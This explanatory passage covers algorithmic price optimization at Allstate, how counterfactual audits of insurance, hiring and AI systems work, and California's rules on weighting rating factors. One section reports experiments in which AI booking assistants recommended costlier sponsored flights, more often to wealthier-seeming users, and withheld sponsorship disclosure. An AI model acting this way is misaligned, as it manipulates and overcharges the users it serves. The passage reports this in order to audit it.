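- using a customer's propensity to shop for insurance
- adjusting prices for retention at an individual level
- using a customer's propensity to ask questions or file complaints

By 2020, at least 18 states and Washington, D.C., had issued public statements prohibiting price optimization, according to The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology. The law firm Carlton Fields, in *Still No Consensus On Price Optimization In Calif* (2016), described the later statements as more cautious, expressing concern without prohibiting any particular practice.

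The NAIC also recommended that two customers with the same risk profile pay the same premium for the same coverage. But the paper defines a risk profile as the set of characteristics in the insurer's own rating plan. If the plan contains enough characteristics, hardly any two customers will have the same profile, and the insurer can follow the rule while charging nearly everyone a different premium.

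### Allstate's 2013 filing in Maryland

Allstate's plan for car insurance in Maryland came close to that. According to the company's new risk model, nearly all of its roughly 93,000 customers in the state were paying the wrong price. Allstate proposed an extra step, called Complementary Group Rating, instead of charging the new model's prices at once. It said this step would avoid extreme price changes that might drive customers away.

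The extra step relied in part on two retention models, which estimated how likely a customer was to renew after a renewal letter and how likely they were to leave mid-policy. The renewal model had 38 inputs, including the age of the youngest driver, the payment method, the current premium, the expected change in premium and the three previous changes. None of these inputs had a name like "willingness to pay", but a model that combines them to predict a customer's reaction to a price rise is estimating something very similar.

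Regulators questioned Allstate about the process on a conference call in December 2013. In a written reply the next month, Allstate said it had divided customers into "micro-segments" by territory, years with the previous insurer, and the gender and birthdate of the oldest driver. For each segment it gave a current premium, an indicated premium from the new risk model, and a selected premium. It said the selected premium came from an iterative process with constraints that reflected "policyholder disruption and business considerations".

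The group factor was then whatever number would produce the selected premium:

group factor = (selected premium − fixed expenses and other premium) ÷ premium the factor applies to

Suppose the new rating plan gave a customer $900 of premium that the factor applied to and $100 that it did not. If Allstate had selected a total of $820, the factor would be (820 − 100) ÷ 900 = 0.8. Allstate chose the price first and calculated the factor from it, whereas in an ordinary rating plan the insurer estimates a relativity from claims and uses it to calculate the price. The factors ranged from 0.1066 to 9.3823, in a table 1,101 pages long.

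Allstate also wrote in the letter that 212 segments, or less than 0.3%, had a final premium outside the range between the current and indicated premiums. There must therefore have been more than 70,000 segments, with an average of at most about 1.3 customers each. Nobody can reliably estimate the cost of insuring so few customers from their own claims.

The same figure shows the weakness of checking only whether prices fall within a range. More than 99.7% of the segments were priced between the current and indicated premiums, a range in which the NAIC would later recommend some tolerance. Regulators had to look at how far each price moved within that range, and why.

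They could do so because they had demanded more information than Allstate first provided, including prices for 92,792 individual policyholders. Allstate supplied this information in 2014, and it went into a public database. The Markup and the consumer organization Consumer Reports later reviewed hundreds of Allstate filings and found no other with enough detail for the same analysis.

Maryland rejected the plan in May 2014. The denial letter said that Allstate's limits on increases did not treat customers with similar risk characteristics equally.

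### Reconstructing the rule

The reporters had the current, indicated and selected premiums, but not the calculation that led from one to another. In the analysis they published in 2020, The Markup and Consumer Reports began by fitting a linear regression. After removing 70 policies without matching census data, they got approximately this formula:

selected premium = −$34.51 + 0.94 × current premium + 0.12 × indicated premium

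In this formula, an extra $100 in the current premium raises the selected premium by $94, while an extra $100 in the indicated premium raises it by $12. Allstate's proposed prices therefore depended much more on what customers already paid than on the premiums the new risk model calculated.

The formula accounted for 99.4% of the variation in selected premiums, and an auditor might have stopped there. But the reporters also plotted the errors and found a cluster of customers whom the formula fitted badly. All of them faced increases above 9.5%. The proposed changes fell into three groups:

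| Proposed change | Policies | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease or no change | 48,700 (52.5%) | At most 0.5% |
| Small increase | 42,191 (45.5%) | Up to about 5% |
| Large increase | 1,831 (2.0%) | 9.5% to 20% |

To find out what separated the groups, the reporters fitted a decision tree with at most three levels of questions. They gave it the current premium, the difference between the indicated and current premiums, and the customer's gender, age and years with the previous insurer. They also tried the median income of the zip code and whether its population was mostly white. They built the tree on 80% of the policies and tested it on the other 20%.

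The tree put 99.69% of the 18,544 test policies in the right group. That figure somewhat overstates how well it did, because large increases were rare. If the tree had labeled all of its predicted large increases as small ones, it would still have been right about 97.8% of the time. Stronger evidence is that it correctly identified 356 of the 366 large increases in the test data and mislabeled only seven other policies as large increases.

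It recovered a simple rule. Customers due a decrease got almost no reduction. Customers due an increase of $381 or more got a rise of up to 20% if they were paying more than $1,883.97 per six months, and about 5% at most if they were paying less. The boundary was not perfectly sharp, since 200 policyholders met both conditions for a large increase but got about 5%. Most of them were paying within $100 of the threshold.

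The reporters illustrated the rule with pairs of customers, including two 32-year-old men in Prince George's County. One was paying $2,617.42, and his premium would have had to rise 21.7% to reach the indicated premium. The other was paying $814.48, and his would have had to rise 21.8%. Allstate proposed to raise the first man's premium by 20.0% and the second man's by 4.8%. The table compares these and other examples from the filing with the indicated cost.

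| Customer | Current premium | Indicated change | Proposed change | Proposed premium as share of indicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 32 | $2,617 | +$568 | +$522 | 99% |
| Man, 32 | $814 | +$178 | +$39 | 86% |
| Woman, 42 | $3,611 | +$1,165 | +$706 | 90% |
| Woman, 42 | $1,885 | +$1,167 | +$86 | 65% |
| Customer due a large discount | $6,150 | −$4,354 | −$6 | 342% |

The examples are less clear-cut than they look. The man with the cheaper policy was due an increase of only $178, so that alone would have kept him from getting a large increase, whatever he was already paying. The woman paying $1,885 was just above the threshold and due far more than $381, which makes her one of the 200 exceptions. The evidence for the rule is the tree's performance on thousands of policies, and the pairs only illustrate it.

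The last column also complicates the headline finding that Allstate had built a "suckers list" of big spenders, because everyone in the table, including those with the steepest increases, would have paid less than their indicated premiums. Allstate was making some customers close a larger share of the gap between their current and indicated premiums than others, for no reason found in the risk model. The clearest losers were people due a discount, who were overpaying by $218.47 on average and would have got $2.46 back. The Markup estimated the lost discounts at more than $10.5 million in the first six months.

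Allstate called this a transition, but the discounts were too small to make that convincing. If the customer paying $6,150 had received the maximum discount of half a percent at every six-month renewal, he would have reached his indicated premium after about 120 years, though Allstate could have offered larger discounts later.

### What the reconstruction leaves open

The plan never took effect in Maryland, and Allstate says it creates different versions of its models for each state. The Markup found retention models in the company's current plans in ten other states but could not tell whether they worked the same way.

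The tree also shows only which inputs are associated with a large increase. The public data left out the number of drivers on each policy, which was an input to both retention models and raises the premium. Some of the apparent effect of the current premium could therefore come from the number of drivers, but that alone seems unlikely to produce such a clear break near $1,884.

It is also unclear what the retention models contributed. Both used the current premium as an input, so the result is what one would expect if Allstate was targeting customers who seemed likely to stay. But limits of half a percent, 5% and 20% look more like constraints that someone typed in than a statistical model's predictions. An auditor can't tell from the selected premiums alone whether the threshold came from predicted loyalty or from a separate business decision. To find out, the auditor would need to know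 what the software was maximizing and under which constraints, and the NAIC suggests that reviewers ask about both. Either way, the gap between the indicated and selected premiums needed a justification.

Allstate didn't challenge the statistics. It told The Markup that its plans comply with state laws, that the proposal aimed to "minimize customer disruption and provide competitive prices", and that the report was misleading because the plan was never used. It also insisted that it had withdrawn the filing, but Maryland's insurance department said that Allstate did so only after receiving the denial letter.

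The company had defended the method in earlier letters to regulators. Its lawyer wrote in one that the new step replaced an "ad hoc, judgmental practice" with "uniform, mathematical rigor". The point about consistency is fair, since a manager's hunches can also be unfair and are harder to inspect, but a formula can consistently apply an improper criterion.

Allstate also told Georgia's regulators that a similar plan used only inputs the state had already approved, and that it did no harm because it left total revenue unchanged. Georgia rejected the plan. The revenue argument fails because some drivers can pay more while the total stays the same, as in the invented insurer's case, where $63 moved from one driver to another. Rich Piazza, chief actuary of Louisiana's insurance department, answered the argument about approved inputs. He told The Markup that the individual inputs bothered him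 less than raising a premium according to the customer's probability of leaving, which he said was "not cost-based."

Allstate's plan would arguably fail even by NAMIC's standard. NAMIC defends correlation because it leads to prices that match expected losses, but Allstate was departing from the losses its own model predicted.

New Mexico approved an Allstate filing without review, as it normally does, and officials there did not know whether the filing contained a retention model. Louisiana asked Allstate whether any state had disapproved the method. Allstate answered in February 2015 that none had, although Maryland had issued a denial letter nine months earlier. An auditor should check such an answer with the other regulators.

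### The California case

California lets insurers use only a limited number of approved inputs, such as driving record and type of car. Andrea Stevenson, a long-standing customer, sued Allstate there in 2015, alleging that it had secretly considered how large a price increase customers would tolerate. According to Carlton Fields, her original complaint accused the company of raising the relativities (price multipliers) for characteristics that were themselves legitimate but were associated with that tolerance.

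Judges found it hard to say what "using" elasticity meant. A similar suit against another insurer, Farmers, described the conduct in the same words as Stevenson's suit against Allstate. The court in the Farmers case took them to mean that the insurer had applied elasticity as an extra factor and charged more than the approved rate. In Stevenson's case, the court understood the claim to be that Allstate had charged exactly the approved rate, but that the rate was improper. Both courts paused the lawsuits so that the state's insurance regulator could investigate.

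The investigation gave experts access to Allstate's internal documents and employee depositions. Edward Cimini, an actuary at the California Department of Insurance, concluded that Allstate gave unduly small discounts to drivers with more than 39 years of experience, whom he considered unlikely to shop around. Allan Schwartz, an actuary for the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, found the same problem in the discounts for good drivers and for customers with several policies. He testified that Allstate knew these customers were less sensitive to price, according to The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 billion*. Consumer Watchdog's *Allstate Price Optimization* gives his estimate of the overcharge, about $1.03 billion from 2012 to 2021.

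Allstate denied ever using price optimization in California. It also pointed out that the state had reviewed and approved its plan in 2011 without raising these objections. The lack of objections may reflect the limits of the review more than the merits of the plan, because a reviewer who sees only the filing cannot know what the company's managers discussed.

The parties agreed to mediation in early 2022, a few months before a scheduled hearing. They settled for $25 million, covering more than 1.2 million policyholders, and a federal court approved the deal in May 2024. Tycko & Zavareei's *Federal Court Approves $25 Million Class Action Settlement Regarding Allstate Auto Insurance* (2024), an announcement by one of the plaintiffs' law firms, reports that Allstate admitted no wrongdoing. The company filed a new rating plan without price optimization and agreed not to use the practice for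 car insurance in California in future. The settlement doesn't establish whether Schwartz was right. It comes to about $21 per policyholder before legal fees, or around 2% of his estimate.

### Permitted inputs, forbidden purpose

If the allegations were true, willingness to pay was not an input to the formula that calculated a Californian's premium. Allstate's staff would have considered it earlier, when they decided how large each discount should be. An auditor who checked the formula's inputs would have found only approved ones. Changing a customer's estimated elasticity would not have changed the price either, because the formula did not use it.

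Suppose the invented insurer starts giving a discount to drivers with 40 years of experience. The claims data support a relativity of 0.70, but the insurer selects 0.80, so these drivers pay about 14% more than their cost supports (0.80 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.14). Justifying the input would not reveal the overcharge, because experience is permitted, predicts losses, is easy to explain, and changes the premium in the right direction. An auditor can find it only by comparing the selected relativity with the one the data support.

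One such gap proves little. Carlton Fields argued that a relativity can have a range of justified values, and that neither the court in Stevenson's case nor California's regulator gave much guidance on telling a lawful motive from an unlawful one. An auditor can learn more by examining many relativities together. If the insurer's choices within each range were unrelated to loyalty, they should fall above and below the indicated value about equally often for loyal customers. If the choices were also independent of each other, the chance that all ten of the most loyal groups would be above their indicated values is about one in a thousand. Such a pattern would justify asking for the retention models and the records of how managers chose the relativities.

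A true statement about inputs may not protect a company in court. Allstate's website listed eight factors that affect a customer's quote, and elasticity was not among them. The judge in Stevenson's case ruled, before any finding on the facts, that the list could be misleading if Allstate had considered elasticity when setting the values of those factors.

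## Changing one input at a time

An auditor who can submit cases to a model can check which inputs it responds to without relying on the company's description. In a counterfactual test, the auditor submits a case, changes one input, submits the case again and compares the two outputs. If the outputs differ by more than chance would explain, the model responds to that input.

### Running the test

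1. Choose cases like those the model handles in practice. Some should be close calls, because a small push can only change a decision that was already close. Realistic cases also make it harder for a system to recognize the test.
2. Copy each case and change only the input in question.
3. Submit everything in random order. If all the men's quotes came on Monday and all the women's on Tuesday, a general price rise on Monday night would look like discrimination.
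4. Submit some cases twice without changing anything. These control pairs show how much the output varies by itself. Websites run pricing experiments, and language models often give different answers to the same question.
5. Subtract one output from the other within each pair, and compare the results with those from the control pairs.

### How many pairs to test

Suppose the auditor wants to detect an average difference of $10 in premiums. Premiums may vary by hundreds of dollars between customers, but the two quotes in a pair usually differ much less, because everything except one input is the same. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of $50, the number of pairs needed is about

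*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 50 ÷ 10)² = 14² = 196

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5% (5% significance). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of $10 (80% power). Detecting a $5 difference would take four times as many pairs, or 784. Without pairing, and with a standard deviation of $300 between customers, the auditor would need about 14,000 customers in each group to detect a $10 difference.

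When outputs vary randomly, the auditor can repeat queries or add cases. Suppose the $50 standard deviation combines a $30 spread in the real effect from case to case with $40 of random variation (30² + 40² = 50²). Submitting each version four times and averaging the answers halves the random part to $20. The standard deviation falls to about $36, so the auditor needs only 102 pairs instead of 196, but 816 queries instead of 392. Adding cases is the better use of limited queries here, though the auditor still needs some repeats to estimate the random variation.

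Many models return a decision instead of a price. Suppose an auditor tests 300 independent pairs and no decision changes. If the true rate of change were *p*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.01. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the input changes no more than about 1% of decisions. If a company screens a million applicants, the input could still change the decision for about 10,000 of them.

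This bound applies only to cases like those tested, and only if the pairs are independent. An auditor would learn much less from ten résumés with 30 pairs of names each than from 300 different résumés.

If 20 of the 300 decisions do change, the direction of the changes matters. Random variation should push about as many decisions one way as the other, and would produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 only about 4% of the time. An even split does not show that the model ignores the input, because the model might be helping some members of a group and harming others. Only a comparison with control pairs can separate that effect from noise.

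### Two audits of Italian car insurance

Italian insurers have used gender in setting premiums, although EU law forbids it. In 2014, Italy's insurance regulator asked them to stop taking country of birth into account. Two insurers had already settled a lawsuit after promising to drop citizenship, but that promise did not cover birthplace. Customers can't easily compare prices themselves because insurers' systems already link their personal information to their tax code, as one driver explained in AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace*.

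Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, used invented drivers. They combined two genders, six birthplaces, three ages, three cities of residence, two cars, two yearly mileages and six claims histories to make 2,592 drivers. They left out 432 of these because 18-year-olds in Italy are not allowed to drive the more powerful of the two cars. Over 17 days in July 2020, they entered the remaining 2,160 on a popular comparison website and collected 19,608 quotes from nine insurers.

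The researchers divided the drivers into 180 blocks of 12. Within a block, only gender and birthplace differed, and they requested the 12 sets of quotes one after another in random order. They then repeated the first query as a control, although a design flaw limited this to the last 71 blocks.

The table shows the differences in the average of the five cheapest quotes for each driver.

| Change | Median difference | Range of the middle 90% | Pairs within €5 |
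|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome, not Milan | +€7 | −€202 to +€240 | 5% |
| Born in Naples, not Milan | +€53 | −€50 to +€331 | 6% |
| Born in Romania, not Milan | +€39 | −€86 to +€225 | 9% |
| Born in Ghana, not Milan | +€84 | −€48 to +€521 | 5% |
| Born in Laos, not Milan | +€78 | −€60 to +€437 | 6% |
| Woman, not man | €0 | −€173 to +€187 | 39% |
| No change (control) | €0 | −€6 to +€11 | 89% |

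The evidence on birthplace is clear, since the differences are much larger than the noise and mostly favor drivers born in Milan. The effect of gender is less obvious because the median difference is zero, and an auditor who looked only at the median would have missed it. But 61% of the gender pairs differed by more than €5, compared with 11% of the control pairs. Changing the driver's gender often changed the price, sometimes in the woman's favor and sometimes in the man's.

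The cheapest quotes for men and women differed partly because different insurers appeared on the results page. Fabris and colleagues found that, in the 5% of pairs where the cheapest quote favored the man by the most, the insurer with his cheapest quote was missing from the woman's page 84% of the time. The audit therefore established that gender affects what customers see, but not whether the cause was insurers' prices, their choice of customers or the comparison website.

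To separate the website's effect on quotes from the insurers', the researchers ran a smaller version of the test on one insurer's own site in December 2020, with 288 drivers and 24 controls. Drivers born in Ghana or Laos were quoted a median of €213 more than drivers born in Milan, and the largest differences exceeded €1,100. Quotes differed by more than €5 in 20% of the pairs that varied gender and in one of the 24 control pairs.

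The result for Laos is especially hard to justify by cost, because only about 69 Laotian citizens lived in Italy, far too few for an insurer to estimate their claims. An insurer once told Italy's anti-discrimination office that it used birthplace as a stand-in for the country where someone learned to drive. That explanation doesn't work for the insurer in the smaller test, because applicants had to state on its form when the driver had arrived in Italy, and the invented drivers had arrived two years before getting their licenses.

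Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 drivers. The website blocked automatic data collection, so they had to enter some queries by hand and drop some values from the original design. Being born in Morocco instead of Milan raised the cheapest quote by a median of €125, and the two quotes in a pair were never within €5 of each other. Being born in China instead of Milan raised the cheapest quote by a median of €103.

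Women's cheapest quotes were €4 higher on average, but quotes for identical queries differed by an average of €7, so the €4 difference means little by itself. The share of pairs with quotes within €5 of each other is more informative. It was 89% when only gender changed and 98% for the controls. This is weaker evidence of an effect than in 2020, though it suggests a difference in the same direction.

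### Names and postcodes in Britain

The mystery shopping for Citizens Advice found price differences by postcode but not by name. It included two areas of Bristol less than two miles apart. According to YourMoney's *Ethnicity penalty adds 280 to car insurance costs*, the average quote was over £280 higher in the area where 44% of people were Black and 18% South Asian than in the area where 87% were white, although the mostly white area had more crime.

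Insurers could accept all of this and still deny using ethnicity. Insurance Post reported that, after a similar test by the BBC, Direct Line said two people with the same postcode and risk profile would pay the same price whatever their names or ethnicity. Higher prices in some postcodes do not contradict this claim, because it is about the effect of changing only a person's name or ethnicity.

The invented insurer could say the same, since relabelling a driver from member to non-member changes the premium by $0. Testing a million more pairs would produce the same result without showing whether area is a proxy for the group, because area stays the same within each pair.

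Changing the postcode changes too much to isolate the effect of ethnicity, because traffic, roads, local repair costs and everything else that differs between the two places change with it. The Bristol crime figures make crime a less likely explanation for that pair of areas, but an auditor needs claims data to assess the others. Comparing what people actually pay is even less controlled. Citizens Advice's *People of colour still paying £250 more on car insurance per year* put the average gap at about £249, which may also reflect differences in age, car and driving record.

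### Hiring decisions by language models

Language models add another difficulty, because the rest of the prompt can determine whether a difference appears at all. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés with different names and asked which candidates should get an interview. Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. Karvonen and Marks found the same with simple prompts, where the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates was below two percentage points in all four open-weight models they tested.

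Karvonen and Marks then kept the instructions against bias in the prompt and added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The gap in Mistral Small, one of the open-weight models, rose from 2 to 11 points. In GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reached 6 to 9 points when the models answered only yes or no. Where gaps appeared, they favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description was the cause, but the gaps were similar after they removed it.

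The gaps in those three commercial models disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning before answering. The gaps came back when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that condition, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. A model that rejects everyone will pass any test of this kind, so an auditor who finds no changed decisions in 300 pairs should also report how many candidates the model accepted.

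These were still not real hiring systems, since the prompts typically had no detailed job description, for example. But the results give auditors good reason to insist on the employer's actual prompt and a sample of real applications. Otherwise a company could pass the audit with a simplified prompt even if its hiring system discriminates under the prompt it normally uses.

Some audits try to identify the individual decisions that a prohibited input changed. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes scoring each applicant twice, the second time with sex, race and age all reset to the values of the favored groups. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the pass mark, the audit flags the decision. Barach tested this on simple statistical models trained for the purpose, not on a language model or an employer's system. One of the test models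 used census data, with a predicted income above $50,000 standing in for a successful application.

In that model, resetting the three inputs changed 8.0% of decisions. Only 0.9% of all decisions went from rejection to acceptance, so almost nine out of ten changes were acceptances that became rejections. In a model this simple, that means at least one input was reset to a value that makes acceptance less likely. That input is probably age, because the audit treats people under 40 as the favored group, but people over 40 tend to earn more. An auditor should check which values of an input make acceptance more likely before choosing the value to compare against.

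Barach emphasizes that reviewing the 5% of decisions whose scores changed most would find 55% of the wrongly rejected applicants, compared with 6% for a review based on group membership. But anyone who has scored every applicant twice already knows which decisions changed and doesn't need to rank them, so this advantage matters less than it seems.

Barach also tried reversing every decision that had changed in the test. This raised women's acceptance rate from 8% to 45% of men's. A large gap remained because the model also used education and working hours, which differ between men and women and which the test had not changed.

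### Sponsors and AI recommendations

The input under test can be the company's own commercial interest as well as a detail about a person. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, and promised that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" (OpenAI, 2026).

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models behave when their instructions mention sponsors. Each of 23 models acted as a flight-booking assistant for a company that earns commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the assistant to favor those airlines but did not require it. When the user asked for a recommendation, the assistant had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar unsponsored one at little more than half the price.

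Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial, so a preference for particular airlines cannot explain the results. An auditor who wanted a strict counterfactual test would also repeat each request without the sponsorship instruction and count how often the recommendation changed.

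The researchers also varied how wealthy the user seemed. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users whose details suggested wealth and 49% of those who seemed disadvantaged. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 74% and 27%. Nobody had told the models to estimate what each user would tolerate, but they acted much as if they were doing so. A company could therefore truthfully say that it never calculates willingness to pay, even if its assistant infers something similar from the conversation and uses it.

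*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on ten new models and two from the original study. The new models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average fell to 1%. Customers can benefit from asking this way, but an auditor who happened to phrase every test question like this would wrongly conclude that sponsorship had almost no effect.

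Small technical choices had equally large effects. Maier and colleagues used another language model to judge the replies, and at first limited its answers to 64 tokens (word fragments). The judge often used all of them on reasoning and returned no verdict, which made the rate of sponsored recommendations look like 4.7%. In a related test of whether assistants disclose sponsorship, the judge was given the assistant's private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the customer. Assistants therefore appeared to hide the sponsorship in 3% of cases, when the correct figure was about 70%. An auditor should read a sample of the replies in full before trusting any automatic count.

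Neither experiment tests OpenAI's promise, because the researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves. An outside test would have to use the live product. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that in most research on AI product recommendations, researchers wrote the queries and sent them through a programming interface instead of the version consumers use. In its launch announcement, OpenAI limited ads to logged-in adults on the two cheapest tiers, Free and Go.

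To test whether advertising affects a chatbot's answers, auditors could recruit an advertiser and switch its campaign on and off at random while matched accounts on the same tier ask the same questions. This would be better than comparing a free account with a paid one, since the two might also differ in the model or its settings. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit by Emma Lurie and colleagues that used 91 simulated users and collected 3,602 ads. That audit compared ads across users with different incomes and ethnic backgrounds, and auditors could use a similar set of accounts to compare answers.

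### Changing too much or too little

Some inputs cannot sensibly change alone. A driver who has held a license for 14 years cannot be 18, and a model's price for such a person is weak evidence of how it treats real customers. Fabris and colleagues therefore gave their 18-year-old drivers no experience, their 25-year-olds seven years and their 32-year-olds 14. This was sensible, but their result for age combines the effects of age and experience. An auditor who changes linked inputs this way should report one result for all of them.

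In text, a change often carries information that the auditor did not intend. Karvonen and Marks also tested whether models infer race from a college, by adding an alumni group to résumés without names. They compared Howard with Georgetown and Morehouse with Emory, pairs matched roughly by location and academic standing. The models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, but the researchers acknowledged that a college can still signal prestige or academic focus. Their best evidence that race was responsible came from altering how the models represent race internally.

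With black-box access, an auditor can reduce this problem by using many names or phrasings for each group. The auditor can also swap names within the same group as a control. If that changes the decision as often as swapping between groups does, the model is probably reacting to the names themselves rather than the race they suggest.

Changing one input at a time can also miss inputs that affect the decision only in combination. Suppose an applicant scores 40, the pass mark is 50, and being a woman and being over 40 years old each lower her score by six points. Changing either one raises her score to 46, which is still a rejection, but changing both raises it to 52, which is a pass. Barach's method would catch this because it resets everything at once, though the flag alone wouldn't show which inputs were responsible.

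Fabris and colleagues tested every combination of seven inputs, but this soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Thirty inputs with two values each have more than a billion combinations. With fewer tests, an auditor can change one input while drawing the others at random from real cases, and check whether the effect is much larger in some kinds of case than in others. This will find common interactions but can easily miss rare ones.

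An audit can miss the influence of an input that nobody thought to vary. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) gives an example from a simulated shopping assistant. The assistant asks what the customer wants, and a separate recommender picks a product based on the answers. A platform that profits from a particular laptop with a long battery life could have the assistant ask about battery life and not about weight. The customer answers truthfully, and the recommender follows the answers without receiving the sponsor's name. An auditor who gave the recommender the same answers with different sponsors would find no effect. To detect the influence, the auditor would have to change the sponsor before the conversation starts and let the assistant choose its questions again.

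## Measuring how much each input matters

Some companies make promises about how much an input matters. An insurer may say that its prices depend mainly on driving record, or that location plays only a small part. A counterfactual test can show that location has some effect, but to check claims like these, auditors need to quantify each input's influence and compare the results. They can calculate influence in several ways, and different methods can rank different inputs first.

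Californians have argued about how to measure an input's importance since 1988, when voters passed Proposition 103. The law requires car insurers to set premiums by driving safety record, annual mileage and years of driving experience, "in decreasing order of importance", followed by any optional inputs the insurance commissioner approves. It doesn't define importance. In *Spanish Speaking Citizens' Foundation, Inc. v. Low* (2000), the California Court of Appeal noted that the "weight" of an insurance input had no established meaning, actuarial or otherwise, before the law passed.

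### The order of analysis and the size of the effect

One candidate was sequential analysis, a procedure California still requires. The insurer estimates relativities for one input at a time, in the order the law sets, and at each step removes the differences in claims costs that earlier inputs already explain. The two inputs that describe an area, the frequency and severity of its claims, come last under the California Code of Regulations' *Analysis of Rating Factors*.

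In an example an actuary gave the court, drivers with up to four years of experience had a relativity of 1.95 when experience was considered alone. But their driving records and mileage already raised their premiums by 10% on average, so the insurer divided 1.95 by 1.1 and used 1.77 to avoid charging them twice for the same risk.

When two inputs overlap, the one analyzed first gets most of the credit. Insurers argued that the order of analysis was enough to satisfy the law. The state's own 1994 study rejected this argument because an input can come second in the analysis and still hardly change anyone's premium. That objection seems right, since the order determines how inputs share an overlapping risk, while voters had been promised something about what they would pay.

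Hunstad (1995), in *Measuring and Modifying the Effect of Auto Rating Factors*, looked for a measure of the effect on premiums. He worked at the California Department of Insurance. He rejected the gap between an input's highest and lowest relativities because it uses only the extremes, and the median effect because it ignores them. Correlation and regression gave extra importance to extreme cases, whereas he wanted every dollar of difference to count equally. Two methods were left:

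- **Single Omit** calculates each customer's premium with and without the input, ignores the sign of the difference, and averages over all customers.
- **Average Class** takes the average gap between neighboring relativities.

Hunstad illustrated the Single Omit and Average Class weights with an insurer that has five mileage categories, with relativities of 0.50, 0.75, 1.00, 1.20 and 1.60. For a car driven 7,000 miles a year, the premium is $58.50 with the mileage input and $78.00 without it, a difference of $19.50. For a car driven 14,000 miles, the premium is $641.25 with the input and $534.38 without it, a difference of $106.87. The Single Omit weight is the average of these differences over all of the insurer's cars. Hunstad's figure of $63.185 is the average for only these two. The Average Class weight is the average difference between adjacent relativities, (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.40)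 ÷ 4 = 0.275. The two weights are on different scales, so they can't be compared.

Average Class needs no customer data, which makes it easy to calculate and manipulate. Hunstad warned that an insurer could create a category that applies to almost nobody. If an insurer tripled the premium for the 0.1% of customers who drive the most and slightly lowered it for everyone else, the Average Class weight of mileage would be about 2, seven times the weight in Hunstad's example, even though 99.9% of drivers would save only about $2 on a $1,000 premium.

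Hunstad also simulated enforcement of the legal order, using computer models that reproduced insurers' prices for about nine million customers. None of the insurers complied at the start. Under Single Omit, the weight of mileage had to rise by 173% to 2,123%. Under both methods, about 4% of customers would pay at least $100 more for six months of bodily injury coverage, and about 4% would pay at least $100 less. But the choice of method mattered a lot to some groups. With the same standardized categories, drivers licensed for two years or less would pay $94 more on average under Single Omit and $2 more under Average Class.

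### Averaging, splitting and combining inputs

California adopted Single Omit in 1996, but it let insurers average the weights of all their optional inputs before comparing them with the required ones. The court's opinion gives State Farm's weights for liability coverage, in dollars per car:

| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| Driving safety record (required) | 20.65 |
| Annual mileage (required) | 13.64 |
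| Driving experience (required) | 10.51 |
| Area | 34.60 |
| Gender and marital status | 25.10 |
| Years with the insurer | 15.51 |
| One car or several | 14.52 |
| Six other optional inputs, together | 8.44 |
| Average of the ten optional inputs | 9.82 |

State Farm passed because the average for its ten optional inputs, 9.82, was below 10.51, even though area changed premiums far more than driving record did. An insurer can also lower such an average by adding inputs that barely matter. An eleventh optional input with almost no effect would have reduced State Farm's average to about 8.93 without changing the influence of area.

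Consumer groups and three cities sued, and a trial judge ruled that each optional input must weigh less than every required one. The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in December 2000, pointing out that insurers could satisfy the rule by splitting an optional input into several lighter ones. For example, if the required inputs weigh 10, 9 and 8, an insurer could split an area input that weighs 14 into two that weigh 7 each, and both would pass.

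Only a limit on the combined weight would have guaranteed that driving record outweighed area. The court rejected such a limit too, citing unrefuted evidence that area predicted claims better than any other single input. Suppressing area's influence would weaken the link between premiums and cost and make most good drivers pay more. State Farm's actuary predicted that even the trial judge's milder rule would produce average premium changes ranging from an 18% decrease in Los Angeles County to an 85% increase in rural Inyo County. The court thought these figures might be too high because State Farm had merged the two area inputs into one, which made the necessary correction larger.

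Birny Birnbaum, an expert witness for the consumer side, had proposed removing all the optional inputs at once and measuring the combined effect on each car. State Farm's actuary estimated that this would give a weight of about 55.8, whereas the separate weights add up to 98.2. The combined weight is lower because an input that raises a driver's premium by $10 and another that lowers it by $10 cancel out when they are removed together. Joint removal is a good technique for an auditor, whether or not it is the right reading of the law, because splitting an input such as area into several doesn't change the result if the auditor removes them all together.

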